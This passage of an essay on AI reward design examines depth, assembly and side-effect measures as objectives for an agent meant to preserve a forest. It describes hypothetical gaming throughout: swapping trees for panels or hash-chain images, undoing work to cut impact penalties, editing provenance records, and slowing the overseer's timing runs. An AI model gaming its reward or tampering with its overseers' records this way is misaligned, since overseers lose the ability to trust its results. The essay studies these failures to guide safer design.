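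With the usual weights, this average is infinite for every string. Take any program for u and add an instruction to wait T steps before printing. Describing T takes K(T) extra bits, so the new program's weight is smaller by a factor of about 2^(−K(T)), while its running time is at least T. If T = 2ʲ, K(T) is at most about 2 log j bits plus a constant, and the program contributes at least a multiple of

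2ʲ / j²

to the average. At j = 10 this is about 10, and at j = 100 it is about 10²⁶. The contributions keep growing, so their sum has no limit, and the objective becomes infinity minus infinity. A usable average would need a cutoff or much smaller weights for slow programs, and the designer would have to justify the choice.

### How much work the record does

Yudkowsky's argument that no short formula can capture human values also applies to these proposals. The follow-up post replies that the formula is not short once it includes h, because a thorough record of humanity must encode human values somewhere, even if nobody can say where. This answers the claim that the information is missing. But the scrambled record contains the same information, and the machine that produced it did not act on any of it.

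VAuroch pointed out that programmers would have to supply h before the machine started, and that knowing everything a full record needs would already be substantial progress toward specifying human values. In response, sbenthall said that if machines improved slowly enough, people could correct omissions along the way. VAuroch doubted this, because correcting the record requires something better to compare it with, and anyone who had that would already be using it.

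A different complaint came from cousin_it, who asked whether the formula would prefer a future without a stubbed toe to the same future with one. If an objective cannot rank two such similar outcomes, there is no reason to trust its ranking of stranger ones, and designers could not test it on a weak machine first. The reply that the aim was survival, not comfort, reasonably clarifies the formula's scope but does not answer the point about testing.

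In an exchange recorded in *All of sbenthall's Comments + Replies*, Randaly asked why anyone who had specified h would need depth at all, since the designer could forbid the machine from letting h cease to exist. sbenthall defended the formula on the grounds that describing everything that might matter is easier than identifying what is essential. Randaly answered that a direct prohibition could use the same overinclusive record, and that the formula might lead the machine to concentrate on parts of h that nobody cares about. The limit of D(h) supports Randaly, because at best the formula rewards keeping the record recoverable, which a prohibition would achieve without reference to running times.

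Neither rule keeps people alive if h is only data. To protect a living population or a forest, the designer has to compare the world itself with an earlier or expected state.

### Penalties for changing the world

The simplest such rule subtracts a penalty for every departure from the starting state. If s₀ is the state at the start, sₜ the state at time t, d a measure of how much two states differ, and λ the weight of the penalty, then

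reward = task reward − λ × d(sₜ, s₀)

In the valley, this rule reduces the agent's reward for replacing the trees with static, a fast fractal or a landscape from a three-year hash chain, because all three differ from the trees. A photograph still passes if d compares only images taken from above. The rule also protects a gravel pit as strongly as an ancient wood, unless the designer weights the differences by hand.

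The main weakness of penalizing departures from the starting state is that the world changes without the agent. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Once it has moved clear of its starting position, the grid differs from the starting state in ten cells, the five it left and the five it now occupies. If the agent destroys the glider at the start, the grid differs in only five. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to destroy it. In a forest, the same penalty would discourage the agent from letting saplings grow.

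In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley describe a test environment they built from such patterns. The agent moves around a grid that follows the rules of the Game of Life, and it can create or remove live cells near it. Its tasks include building patterns in marked places and clearing unwanted ones. A careless agent can easily wreck other patterns already on the grid, because changing a single cell can set off a chain of further changes.

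Wainwright and Eckersley scored agents separately on their tasks and on their side effects. To measure side effects, they compared the grid after the agent had acted with the grid as it would have developed if the agent had done nothing. A glider left alone adds nothing to the side-effect score, while a destroyed one counts as damage. They measured the difference by how far live cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other, so a pattern displaced by one cell counts for much less than a missing one. Agents trained only on the task reward performed well but caused large side effects. This shows how readily damage occurs when the reward omits it, but it provides little evidence about how well a penalty would work, because these agents had no incentive to avoid damage.

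Penalizing an agent for differences between the world and what would have happened without it gives the agent an incentive to undo its own work. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) describes an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. An agent rewarded for putting out a forest fire could reduce its penalty by burning the trees afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and they penalize the agent for making other states harder to reach.

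Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli used a related penalty in SafeLife. Their *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) gives the agent an extra, randomly generated goal and estimates Q(s, a), the future reward it could earn on that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty is proportional to

| Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing) |

The agent has to avoid changing its ability to achieve the extra goal, but never has to pursue it. An action that destroys many patterns is likely to change that ability. With a single such goal, agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, though they performed modestly worse.

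This penalty doesn't require a list of valuable patterns or an estimate of depth, but it protects a structure only to the extent that losing it changes what the agent could do later. If felling the forest leaves the agent just as able to achieve its extra goal, the penalty is zero.

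## Measures that depend on how an object was actually made

Logical depth reflects a plausible history based on the object alone. Two panels with identical pixels have the same depth, even if one shows a photograph of an old forest and the other shows random output that happened to match it. To treat the panels differently, a designer needs information that the pixels do not contain.

Thermodynamic depth depends on the physical process that produced the object. The assembly index, like logical depth, ignores how the object was actually made, but it considers only histories in which parts join together, while logical depth considers every possible computer program. A designer can also check directly where objects came from instead of scoring them.

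### Thermodynamic depth

The physicists Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels introduced thermodynamic depth in 1988. Crutchfield and Shalizi, in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, quote their description of complexity as a "measure of how hard it is to put something together". The calculation starts with a list of coarse states that a system can be in, such as molten, cooling and solid. A history is a sequence of these states that ends in the present one, s. The thermodynamic depth of s is

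D(s) = − Σ P(h | s) log₂ P(h | s)

The sum runs over all histories h of a chosen length that end in s, and P(h | s) is the probability of each one, given that the system is now in s. The depth is zero if only one history leads to s, and 10 bits if 1,024 equally likely histories do, because it takes 10 bits to specify which of them occurred. The present state no longer contains those bits because the system has discarded them into its surroundings, usually as heat.

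After Bennett presented logical depth at a conference, the physicist Wojciech Zurek asked him about thermodynamic depth. Bennett answered that it depends on an object's history and not just its state. He gave the example of igneous rock, which forms when molten rock cools. It is thermodynamically deep because its history involved a lot of dissipation, but logically shallow because a short computation can skip most of that history. A reward for thermodynamic depth would give an agent some reason to spare rocks that a reward for logical depth would not protect, but it would also encourage the agent to melt gravel and let it cool again.

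### How the choice of states changes the answer

Lloyd and Pagels said their measure, thermodynamic depth, is low for complete order and complete randomness. They classed salt crystals and gases at equilibrium as shallow, and the self-assembly of protein complexes as deep. Crutchfield and Shalizi show that these results depend on the states Lloyd and Pagels chose for their examples, because the definition has no rule for choosing states.

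If a designer lumps everything into one state, only one history is possible and every object has a depth of zero. If the designer splits each state into 1,024 equally likely, trivially different versions, each step adds 10 bits, so a history of 1,000 steps gains 10,000 bits even though the object has not changed. The designer can make the depth arbitrarily large by adding more distinctions.

Even with fixed states, thermodynamic depth increases with randomness. Crutchfield and Shalizi prove that, over a long run, it grows at the same rate per step as the Shannon entropy of the sequence of states. In their example, a system jumps at random among three equally likely states. Each step adds log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the depth grows without limit even though the system does nothing of interest.

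Crutchfield and Shalizi repair the definition by grouping histories into the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions about the future. The system that jumps at random then has only one causal state, since its past never helps predict its future, and its depth stops growing. This removes the reward for coin tosses, but an agent could still earn an unlimited score from a simple process. One of their examples repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), while an instrument reports only whether x is above a threshold. Under the repaired definition, the depth still grows by about 0.68 bits per measurement. A device that took a million measurements a second would add 680,000 bits a second for as long as it ran.

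### Earning depth by wasting energy

An agent rewarded for thermodynamic depth has a reason to be inefficient. A modern transistor dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules in each irreversible operation, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025). The paper's figure for thermal energy at room temperature puts the physical minimum for erasing a bit at about 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If all the dissipation in a panel's history counts, each operation adds about 29,000 bits, so switching to more efficient chips would lower the agent's score.

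The agent could also compute the same picture 1,000 times and delete all but the last result. The picture's thermodynamic depth would rise about a thousandfold, but its logical depth would stay the same, because the fastest plausible history leaves out the repeats. Thermodynamic depth also doesn't favor living things over appliances. Reilly and Lloyd put a person's metabolism at about 100 watts, and a 100-watt heater in the same room produces entropy at about the same rate.

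If a designer counted only the least dissipation that any physical process would need to produce the object, the score would depend on the most efficient possible history instead of the actual one. This dependence was the reason for moving away from logical depth. Reilly and Lloyd use a minimum of this kind to define the physical memory cost of a computation. They also show that when a machine makes errors at a constant rate, the resources needed to correct them grow with the number of steps, so the minimum would not stop slow generators either, and a longer hash chain would still score higher.

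### The assembly index

The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. For molecules the basic parts are chemical bonds, and for strings they are single characters. The chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed the index as part of assembly theory, which is meant to recognise the products of evolution without assuming anything about their biochemistry.

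Take the strings 01010101 and 00011101. Each has four zeros and four ones, so counting symbols gives both the same Shannon entropy. Their shortest constructions differ:

```
01010101                     00011101
1.  0 + 1       = 01         1.  0 + 1        = 01
2.  01 + 01     = 0101       2.  0 + 01       = 001
3.  0101 + 0101 = 01010101   3.  0 + 001      = 0001
                             4.  0001 + 1     = 00011
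                             5.  00011 + 1    = 000111
                             6.  000111 + 01  = 00011101
```

The first string has an index of 3. No shorter construction exists, because a join can at most double the length of the longest part. The second has an index of 6, only one less than the seven joins needed to add its characters one at a time.

A high index is not enough to show that anything selected the object, since a long series of accidents can produce something complicated once. Assembly theory therefore also counts copies. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, define the assembly A of a collection as

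A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

where the sum runs over the different kinds of object, aᵢ is the assembly index of kind i, nᵢ is its number of copies, and N is the total number of objects. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 objects in a sample are copies of something with an index of 15, and all the others occur once. Then A is e¹⁵ × 99/1,000, or about 324,000. Doubling the number of copies roughly doubles the score, while one more joining step multiplies it by 2.7. A newer version of the formula, in *The Physics of Causation* (2026), adds a constant for the type of object but still depends on the index and the number of copies.

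An object that occurs only once adds nothing to A, because n − 1 is zero. This makes sense for detecting life but is a serious problem in a reward for preserving it. If the objects are whole organisms, the last member of a species adds nothing, and neither does an oak unless another one is identical to it. Counting molecules avoids this problem, since living cells contain many identical proteins, but the agent could then fell the trees and keep its reward by storing their proteins in a freezer.

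### Separating living from non-living samples

In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) tested whether the assembly index can distinguish the products of life. They first modelled molecules forming by random joining and found that one with an index between 15 and 20 had a chance of about one in 10²³ of forming, or roughly one molecule in a mole.

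They then looked for a way to estimate the index for molecules of unknown structure. A tandem mass spectrometer selects one kind of molecule, breaks it up and records the masses of the fragments as peaks. Molecules with many different parts should produce many peaks. For more than 100 small molecules and peptides, the number of peaks correlated with the calculated index, with a coefficient of 0.89.

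Marshall and colleagues then tested mixtures. The living or biologically made samples included *E. coli*, yeast, seawater, beer and whisky. The non-living ones included extracts of granite and limestone, and products of the Miller–Urey experiment, which passes sparks through simple gases. The team also analysed coal, burned yeast and several samples whose identity they did not know, including one from the Murchison meteorite. In each mixture they broke up the 15 most abundant types of molecule within a set mass range. Only samples produced by living things gave an index above about 15.

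Some biological samples, including bay sediment and some of the Scotch whisky, stayed below the threshold, so a low index does not rule out life. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* challenges the inference from a high index to life. It calculates the index of molecule-like clusters that form in water without help from life and later become part of minerals. The most complex known clusters, in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite, reach 21, so an index of 15 is not by itself unambiguous evidence of life.

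Assembly theory also requires many copies of an object, but these are hard to count in a mineral. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) explains that structure in minerals repeats at several scales, interrupted by random defects, so the number of copies depends on the scale someone chooses. Measuring the assembly index has become easier. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use machine learning to infer it from mass spectra, and say that careful calibration and standard instrument settings would make the predictions more reliable.

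### The dispute over compression

A group led by Hector Zenil, who also criticised the ethics of logical depth, argues that the assembly index adds nothing to existing compression methods. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) treats it as an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) argues that it belongs to the Lempel–Ziv family of compressors and approximates Shannon entropy at about the same rate as they do. Lempel–Ziv compressors, commonly used in ZIP files, read data from start to finish and replace repeated pieces with short references to earlier ones.

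The group has also criticised the life-detection results, in papers including *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024). A King's College London announcement, *King's researchers challenge validity of assembly theory of everything hypothesis*, reports that ordinary statistical and compression algorithms can achieve the same results as assembly theory.

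Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) answer with counterexamples in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters equally often, so they have the same Shannon entropy and the same Huffman code, which gives common letters shorter symbols. But their assembly indices are 4 and 5, respectively. The index also differs from one Lempel–Ziv method on strings of one repeated letter. After n steps the method can cover about n²/2 letters, whereas n joins can produce 2ⁿ.

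Two papers in 2026 clarified the mathematics for strings. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (Masierak, 2026) proves that a string's assembly index equals the size of the smallest grammar of a certain type that generates it. Each rule in such a grammar replaces one symbol with two others, so the join 0 + 1 = 01 becomes the rule A → 01. Finding the smallest grammar is a long-standing problem in data compression and is NP-hard, so no method can solve it quickly for every string unless P equals NP.

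In *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem*, Bieniawski (2026) uses this result to answer Zenil's group. The table compares the index with the number of joins that LZD, a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, uses for the same strings.

| String | Assembly index | Joins used by LZD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 repeated 64 times | 6 | 18 |
| 012 repeated 9 times | 6 | 11 |
| 1010201111101112 | 10 | 11 |
| The same string backwards | 10 | 12 |

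A string's index does not determine its LZD total, or vice versa. Bieniawski accepts that the index is only a loose upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, because a grammar cannot express everything a program can.

For strings, then, the assembly index is a compression measure, though not the one the critics named. Some assembly theorists now use this connection. *Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which Walker co-authored, uses grammar algorithms to find limits on the index quickly. Kempes and colleagues had already argued that equivalence to an optimal compression method would not undermine assembly theory, because the theory's purpose is to describe how physical objects form.

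The proofs do not show whether the index identifies living samples better than simpler statistics do, which is the practical question. Kempes and colleagues reply that only the index has a demonstrated connection to what a mass spectrometer measures, and they expect it to make fewer errors than purely computational measures. The connection to measurement is a good reason for a chemist to prefer the index, but the prediction of fewer errors needs to be tested by running both kinds of method on new samples.

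### Fractals, static and factories

An ordinary fractal has a very low assembly index. For example, a right-angled Sierpinski triangle on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 black and white cells, more than a million in all, can be built in 48 joins if each join places one rectangle beside or above another. Each size of the triangle consists of three copies of the previous size and one blank square, which take three joins to put together. Two more joins double the blank square's width and height for the next size. Building up from single cells to the full grid takes ten rounds of three joins for the triangle and nine rounds of two for the blank square.

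Static of the same size almost always needs more than 30,000 joins. Each join combines two parts in one of two directions, so 30,000 joins can produce fewer than 2^923,000 of the 2^1,048,576 possible pictures, a negligible fraction. The index therefore solves the fractal problem but gives static a high score, which logical depth prevented. Requiring copies does not help, because the agent can display the same static on two panels. Since the index appears in an exponent, that one pair would outweigh nearly everything else in the valley.

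The agent gains nothing extra by using a slow generator under this measure. Kempes and colleagues consider a polymer, a long chain molecule, whose units encode the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program can calculate those digits, but the polymer's index is about the same as that of a random polymer of equal length, because nothing in nature was running the program when the molecule formed. This is a sensible rule for judging whether a molecule could have arisen without life. If the index is used as a reward, however, output from a fast pseudorandom generator scores as well as output from a hash chain that took three years to compute.

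Factories can also mass-produce objects with a high index. Marshall and colleagues use Taxol, a cancer drug that also occurs in yew trees, as an example of a molecule too complicated to form by chance in detectable amounts. They model it with a path of 30 joins and estimate its probability at between one in 10³⁵ and one in 10⁶⁰. Yet drug companies make it routinely, and a single gram contains about 7 × 10²⁰ copies.

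Assembly theorists do not regard this as an error. *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* calls such drugs technosignatures, or signs of technology. A probe that found Taxol on another planet would be right to report life or machines. The commentary *Assembly Theory* adds that the theory makes no assumptions about what is being selected or how. But an agent rewarded for A could replace the forest with a drug factory and be rewarded for what the factory makes.

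The designer also has to decide what counts as a part. Sharma and colleagues expect the theory to apply to images, languages and technology, but say the challenge in each case is finding joining operations with a clear physical meaning. Forming a chemical bond is such an operation, but joining rectangles of pixels is not, and it is unclear what the parts of a forest should be.

### Elliot's argument about faked nature

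Provenance is the documented origin and history of an object. Art dealers use it to decide whether a painting is genuine. A designer could use it to reward an agent only for the forest that was already in a valley, but would then have to justify preferring the original forest to a perfect replacement.

The philosopher Robert Elliot gave the best-known argument for such a preference in his 1982 essay "Faking Nature". In his example, a company wants to mine sand dunes and promises to restore them afterwards. The company's defence is what Elliot calls the restoration thesis, the claim that destroying something valuable does no lasting harm if someone later creates something of equal value in its place. He grants for the sake of argument that the restoration could be perfect, but still rejects the thesis.

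Elliot compares the restored dunes to a forged painting. A forgery may look identical to the original, but it lacks some of the original's value because the artist did not paint it. Someone given a beautiful bone carving will also value it less on learning that the carver killed a person to get the bone. Elliot thinks people value wild places partly because unbroken natural processes connect those places to their past. Mining ends that continuity, and no later work can restore it.

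Elliot argues that replacing a rich natural place with an equally rich artificial one involves a loss. He treats naturalness as only one source of value, so a restored dune can still be worth a great deal, and turning a barren place into a rich artificial one may be a good thing.

One objection is that the loss exists only in the mind of someone who knows the history, since the birds nest equally well in either forest. Elliot answers that a lover of wilderness who visits a fake has been cheated, even if they never find out. People who care only about what visitors experience, or about the birds, will not accept this. The comparison with art also has a weakness, because a forest has no artist, and much of a painting's value comes from what the artist achieved.

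The philosopher Eric Katz goes further than Elliot in "The Big Lie" (1992), arguing that a restored landscape is an artefact people design for their own purposes, and that presenting it as nature conceals human domination. Andrew Light replied to both in "Ecological Restoration and the Culture of Nature" (2000). He distinguishes malicious restoration, which serves as an excuse for new damage, from benevolent restoration, which repairs damage already done. Elliot's argument is much stronger against malicious restoration, and so is the case for withholding a reward. An agent that fells the forest and replants it should not get the same reward as if it had left the trees alone, but there is little reason to discourage it from replanting after a storm.

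In "The Trouble with Wilderness" (1995), William Cronon argues that places Americans think of as untouched often have a long human history. A rule that accepted only land free of human influence would exclude most of the forests people want to protect. The designer can avoid this by choosing a starting date and requiring that the forest has existed continuously since then, regardless of how it originated.

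### What a provenance check needs

Surveyors have to record the valley before the agent starts work. They could map the larger trees, sequence DNA from their leaves and store dated aerial images. The agent must not be able to edit these records, since an agent that gains from felling the forest also has a reason to change them.

Cryptography can protect the files once they exist. Each surveyor signs entries with a private key, so nobody else can forge an entry in that surveyor's name without the key. Each entry also includes a hash of the one before it. If the agent changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The agent could recalculate every later hash, so the surveyors regularly publish the latest one in several places that the agent does not control. To rewrite the record, the agent would then have to steal the keys and change all of the published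 copies.

None of this makes an entry true. If a surveyor signs a false report, or a camera sends images the agent generated, the system preserves the falsehood just as securely. The designer therefore needs inspectors who are independent of the agent and visit places it cannot predict. They should also check features that are hard to move or fake. A tree's DNA and location together are much better than a metal tag, which the agent can nail to another tree. Radioactive carbon in the wood can also partly confirm a tree's age, because nuclear tests nearly doubled the amount in the air by the mid-1960s, and the rings that trees grew at the time show the rise.

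With a reliable record, it no longer matters how long a substitute took to make. A panel that took three years of hashing fails, like one that took a second, because it was not in the valley on the starting date. Certified computing time would not help the agent, since it would only prove that the panel had a different origin from the forest. A perfect photograph would fail too, as would a plantation with the same evolutionary past as the original trees. The rule also protects a glacier or an old rock, whatever its logical depth.

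Provenance does not measure value, however. The gravel pit also existed on the starting date, and its history may be better documented than the forest's. People have to decide which structures deserve protection and how much each is worth. The designer must also require the forest to remain alive and in place, because a tree that was cut down and stored would still have a well-documented origin.

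Change over time needs a separate rule. Suppose inspectors accept the valley each year if 99% of last year's trees are still standing. If they count panels as trees, an agent could swap 100 of the 10,000 original oaks for panels every year, pass every inspection, and finish in a century. Comparing the valley with the original survey would expose the substitution, but it would also penalise a healthy forest, where old trees die and seedlings replace them. The record therefore has to track descent. A new oak could count if its DNA shows that its parents grew in the valley or nearby, and if no one cut down an older tree to make room for it. DNA can't show whether someone cut down an older tree, so checking that condition requires someone to have watched the valley.

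## Why depth cannot be computed, and what estimates measure instead

An overseer who rewards an agent for depth has to measure the depth of the forest and of anything that might replace it. No algorithm can do this for every object. Bennett traces this limit to the unsolvability of the halting problem, a basic result about what computers cannot compute. The overseer therefore has to reward an estimate, and the agent will learn to raise the estimate whether or not the depth also increases.

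### From the halting problem to depth

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Running a program that stops will eventually confirm that it does, but a program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one or never. An algorithm that computed depth would settle such cases, so no such algorithm can exist.

The argument is easiest with the simpler rule for depth, which counts every program at most s bits longer than the shortest one. Let s be 100, and suppose an algorithm calculates the depth of any string at that significance. Someone could then use it to decide whether a 1,000-bit program q halts:

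1. Calculate the depth of every 6,200-bit string, and let T be the largest result.
2. Run q for T steps.
3. If q is still running, conclude that it never stops.

Step 3 could be wrong only if q stopped after more than T steps. In that case, we could use q as a timer and run every program shorter than 6,200 bits for as long as q runs. There are fewer than 2^6,200 of these programs, so they leave at least one 6,200-bit string unproduced. Let x be the first such string in dictionary order. By the choice of T, some program for x is at most 100 bits longer than the shortest one and finishes before q stops. That program has at least 6,200 bits, since no shorter program produced x in that time, so the shortest program for x has at least 6,100.

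But the procedure just described also produces the string. It needs the 1,000 bits of q, perhaps 5,000 bits of instructions and a few dozen bits for the numbers, which is less than 6,100 bits in total. This contradiction means q cannot stop after step T, so the algorithm for depth would solve the halting problem. The same reasoning works at any fixed significance if the strings are long enough.

When Bennett presented these ideas, the physicist William Unruh asked whether the halting problem leaves an object's algorithmic information undefined. Bennett answered that it is uncomputable but still well defined. Likewise, the forest has a definite depth on a given computer, even though no general method can find it.

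### What an overseer can prove

Depth is semicomputable, which means that a computation can approach it from only one side. *Algorithmic statistics* defines the version that applies here, in which an algorithm produces ever larger numbers that converge to the true value, with no limit on how long this takes.

Under the statistical definition of depth, b bits of confidence require fast programs to supply less than 2⁻ᵇ of the algorithmic probability P(x). An overseer can simulate every possible program for t steps and add up the exact contribution Pₜ(x) of those that print x. The overseer also needs one program for x, however slow. If it has L bits, P(x) is at least 2⁻ᴸ, so the proof is complete when

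Pₜ(x) < 2^−(L + b)

For example, with a 5,000-bit program and 20 bits of confidence, the fast programs must contribute less than 2^−5,020. The simulation is finite but too long to run in practice, because up to 2ᵗ programs can finish within t steps. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* says that deep objects can be proved deep with exponential effort.

Proving that x is shallow means showing that fast programs contribute a large enough share of P(x), which requires an upper limit on P(x). But a slow program that is still running might later print x and add to P(x), and no general method can rule this out. A string that looks like noise may be the output of such a program. Bennett regards this open-endedness as a necessary part of science, in which some phenomena always look more random and less deep than they are.

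The Sierpinski picture was an exception because its fast program has only 504 bits, so the obvious limit P(x) ≤ 1 was enough. For static or a photograph, the shortest known fast program may take millions of bits, and the same limit is almost uninformative at the levels a designer would use.

Sophistication is harder to prove than depth. Finzi and colleagues cite Chaitin's theorem that every proof system has some limit L such that no proof in the system shows that the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a particular string x exceeds L. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some string had a Kolmogorov complexity above a billion bits, then print that string. The program would have far fewer than a billion bits, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Finzi and colleagues say that L is often no more than a few thousand. Sophistication cannot exceed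 K(x) by more than a constant, so no proof in the system can show that a particular string has sophistication much above L either.

An overseer also has to decide whether to reward objects whose depth nobody has proved. Rewarding only proved depth would leave the forest unprotected, because nobody has a short program that produces it. Rewarding any object that has a short, slow program with no known shortcut would favor the agent, which can supply such a program for its hash chain. Rewarding everything that nobody has proved shallow would include television static.

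### Lower bounds and secret keys

A general theorem about what a process produces could let the overseer avoid the exponential simulation, but such theorems are hard to obtain while nobody knows whether P equals PSPACE. A closed system of N black or white cells has 2ᴺ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 cells. If its rule depends only on the present state, the system must start repeating after at most 2ᴺ steps. Bennett explains that the deepest state such a system could reach would take about 2ᴺ steps to compute but need memory for only N cells. If P equals PSPACE, a better algorithm could predict the result in a number of steps that grows only as a power of N. If that number were N³, 300 cells would take 27 million steps.

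Secure pseudorandom generators would rule out such an algorithm, but they would also prevent anyone from measuring depth efficiently. A generator G is secure if no efficient test D can reliably tell its output for a random seed s from a sequence u of coin tosses. In symbols,

| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] | < ε

where Pr means probability and ε shrinks faster than one over any power of the seed's length. An efficient test is one whose running time grows only as a power of the length of its input.

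If secure pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient meter of depth is accurate for every object. To see why, let G be such a generator and s a 256-bit seed. Take a deep picture x and flip its bits wherever G(s) has a 1 to get y. A short program containing s and the instructions for G recovers x from y almost at once, so by the slow growth law y is about as deep as x, apart from a loss of perhaps a few thousand bits of significance. Genuine static is shallow. If an efficient meter reliably gave y a higher score than static, it could be used to break the generator. If it gave both the same score, it would be wrong about one of them.

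The agent can avoid this problem by leaving its substitute unscrambled, or by revealing the seed if that raises the score. But a deep natural structure that happens to look random would get the same score as noise, and nobody would have a key to show that it isn't noise.

### Whether a hard reward slows the agent

In the 2014 discussion of how to preserve humanity with relative depth, sbenthall suggested that uncomputability might make the proposal safer, because a machine trying to maximize depth would get bogged down computing it. A critic replied that the same is true of any objective that is hard to optimize, so this is no particular reason to choose depth.

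An agent can also improve its score without knowing it exactly, contrary to what the suggestion assumes. A chess player can see that winning a queen helps without calculating the exact value of the position, and an agent can see that a chain of 10¹⁶ hashes is probably about ten times as deep as a chain of 10¹⁵. If the agent did need exact values, it would have a reason to take over more computers to compute them.

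During training, the agent receives an estimate of depth at every step. The estimate has to be quick to compute, or training would take too long. The difficulty of computing true depth therefore hinders only the overseer who wants to check whether the estimate is right.

### Timing a decompressor

The most direct way to estimate depth is to compress an object and time how long a computer takes to restore it. The compressed file stands in for a nearly shortest program, and the decompression time stands in for that program's running time. Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel tried this in *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) on 56 black-and-white images of 600 by 600 pixels. They saved each image as a PNG, a format that loses no detail, and used two other programs to shrink the files by another 10 to 20%.

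Background activity on a computer disturbs such short timings. Zenil and colleagues switched off wireless and power-saving features, warmed up the processor before each experiment, cleared the cache between measurements, and averaged at least 30 runs with the images in different orders. The images fell into eight groups whose times differed by more than the remaining noise.

The ranking looks sensible at first. Microprocessors, faces, cities and engines came out near the top, random-looking images were second to last and plain ones last. The times had no significant correlation with the sizes of the compressed files, so they measured something that compressed size alone does not. In another test, the group added black lines to a white image until it was almost entirely black. The decompression time rose and then fell, as hoped, since the series began and ended with plain images.

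But fractals were also in the top group, along with the faces and cities. An agent rewarded for decompression time could replace the forest with a fractal, which is one of the easiest substitutes to generate.

The range of scores was also very narrow. The slowest image took 2.46 times as long as the fastest, a difference of 0.095 seconds, so the two times were about 0.16 and 0.065 seconds. On a two-gigahertz laptop, 0.16 seconds is roughly 900 processor cycles per pixel, including overhead. PNG decompression mostly copies earlier pieces of the file and adds small corrections. The format has no instruction that could make the decompressor hash a number a quadrillion times, so decompression time cannot reflect a long computation behind an image. A landscape generated from a seed that took three years of repeated hashing to compute would take about as long to decompress as the same kind of landscape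 generated from an ordinary seed.

Zenil and colleagues call decompression time a lower bound on logical depth. That holds only if no shorter program prints the image faster, and the program that generates a fractal may be both shorter and faster. They also found sudden jumps in the timings, which they attribute to the image format's choice of filters, the rules for predicting each pixel from its neighbours. An agent could time thousands of patterns and keep the one that triggers the slowest combination of filters. If it had access to the overseer's computer, it could also lengthen the measured time by running other programs during the test.

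They suggest using several compressors and calling one image deeper than another only if it takes longer to decompress with all of them. This would make quirks of a single format harder to exploit, but it would not reveal a slow generator unless one of the compressors could find the generator's program.

### Tables of small machines

Compressors also fail on short strings, because a file that includes decompression instructions can be longer than the string itself. For records of animal behaviour, which often have only a few tens of symbols, *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2015) instead uses a method that runs a huge number of very small programs and records what they print.

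Their programs were Turing machines, simple model computers that move along a tape and read or write one symbol at a time according to a fixed table. They sampled about 2.8 trillion machines with five internal states and two symbols, and started each on a blank tape. If a fraction m(x) of the outputs are the string x, the estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity is

K(x) ≈ −log₂ m(x)

because a string with a short program should turn up more often. The estimate of its depth is the running time of the smallest machine that prints it.

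Zenil and colleagues applied the method to ants passing on directions to food, the flight paths of fruit flies and the choices of rats in a competitive task. The results supported earlier findings, including that flies do not turn at random even when they have nothing to react to. The method can also detect patterns that follow a rule but have little repetition, such as 1, 2, 3, 4. Ordinary compressors tend to miss these patterns.

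A forest is far too large for such a table. A five-state machine has ten instructions, which take about 45 bits, whereas a program for SHA-256 takes a few thousand. The block decomposition method extends the table to longer strings by cutting them into short blocks and adding up the blocks' values. In its usual form, a block that occurs n times adds its table value once plus log₂ n, so repetition adds little to the total.

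The sum does not reflect any rule that connects one block to the next. Suppose the agent prints all the ten-bit numbers in order, from 0000000000 to 1111111111. A program of one short line can produce the resulting 10,240 bits. Each of the 1,024 possible blocks occurs exactly once, so each adds its full value. A coin-toss string of the same length contains only about 647 different blocks on average, because some repeat, so its estimated Kolmogorov complexity is lower than that of the counting sequence.

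If a designer added up depths in the same way, the agent could look up in the table which blocks take the small machines longest to print, and build its panels from those. It would never have to run a long computation itself, because the people who made the table had already run the machines.

### Programs with a time limit

Another way to avoid the halting problem is to ignore every program that takes more than t steps. A computer can calculate the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity Kᵗ(x) by taking every program no longer than the print program and running each one for up to t steps. This always finishes, but even a 100-bit string would require running more than 10³⁰ programs, so the calculation is possible only in principle.

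Computational depth, Kᵗ(x) − K(x), still contains the uncomputable term K(x). A designer could replace that term with a second, longer time limit T and reward

Kᵗ(x) − Kᵀ(x)

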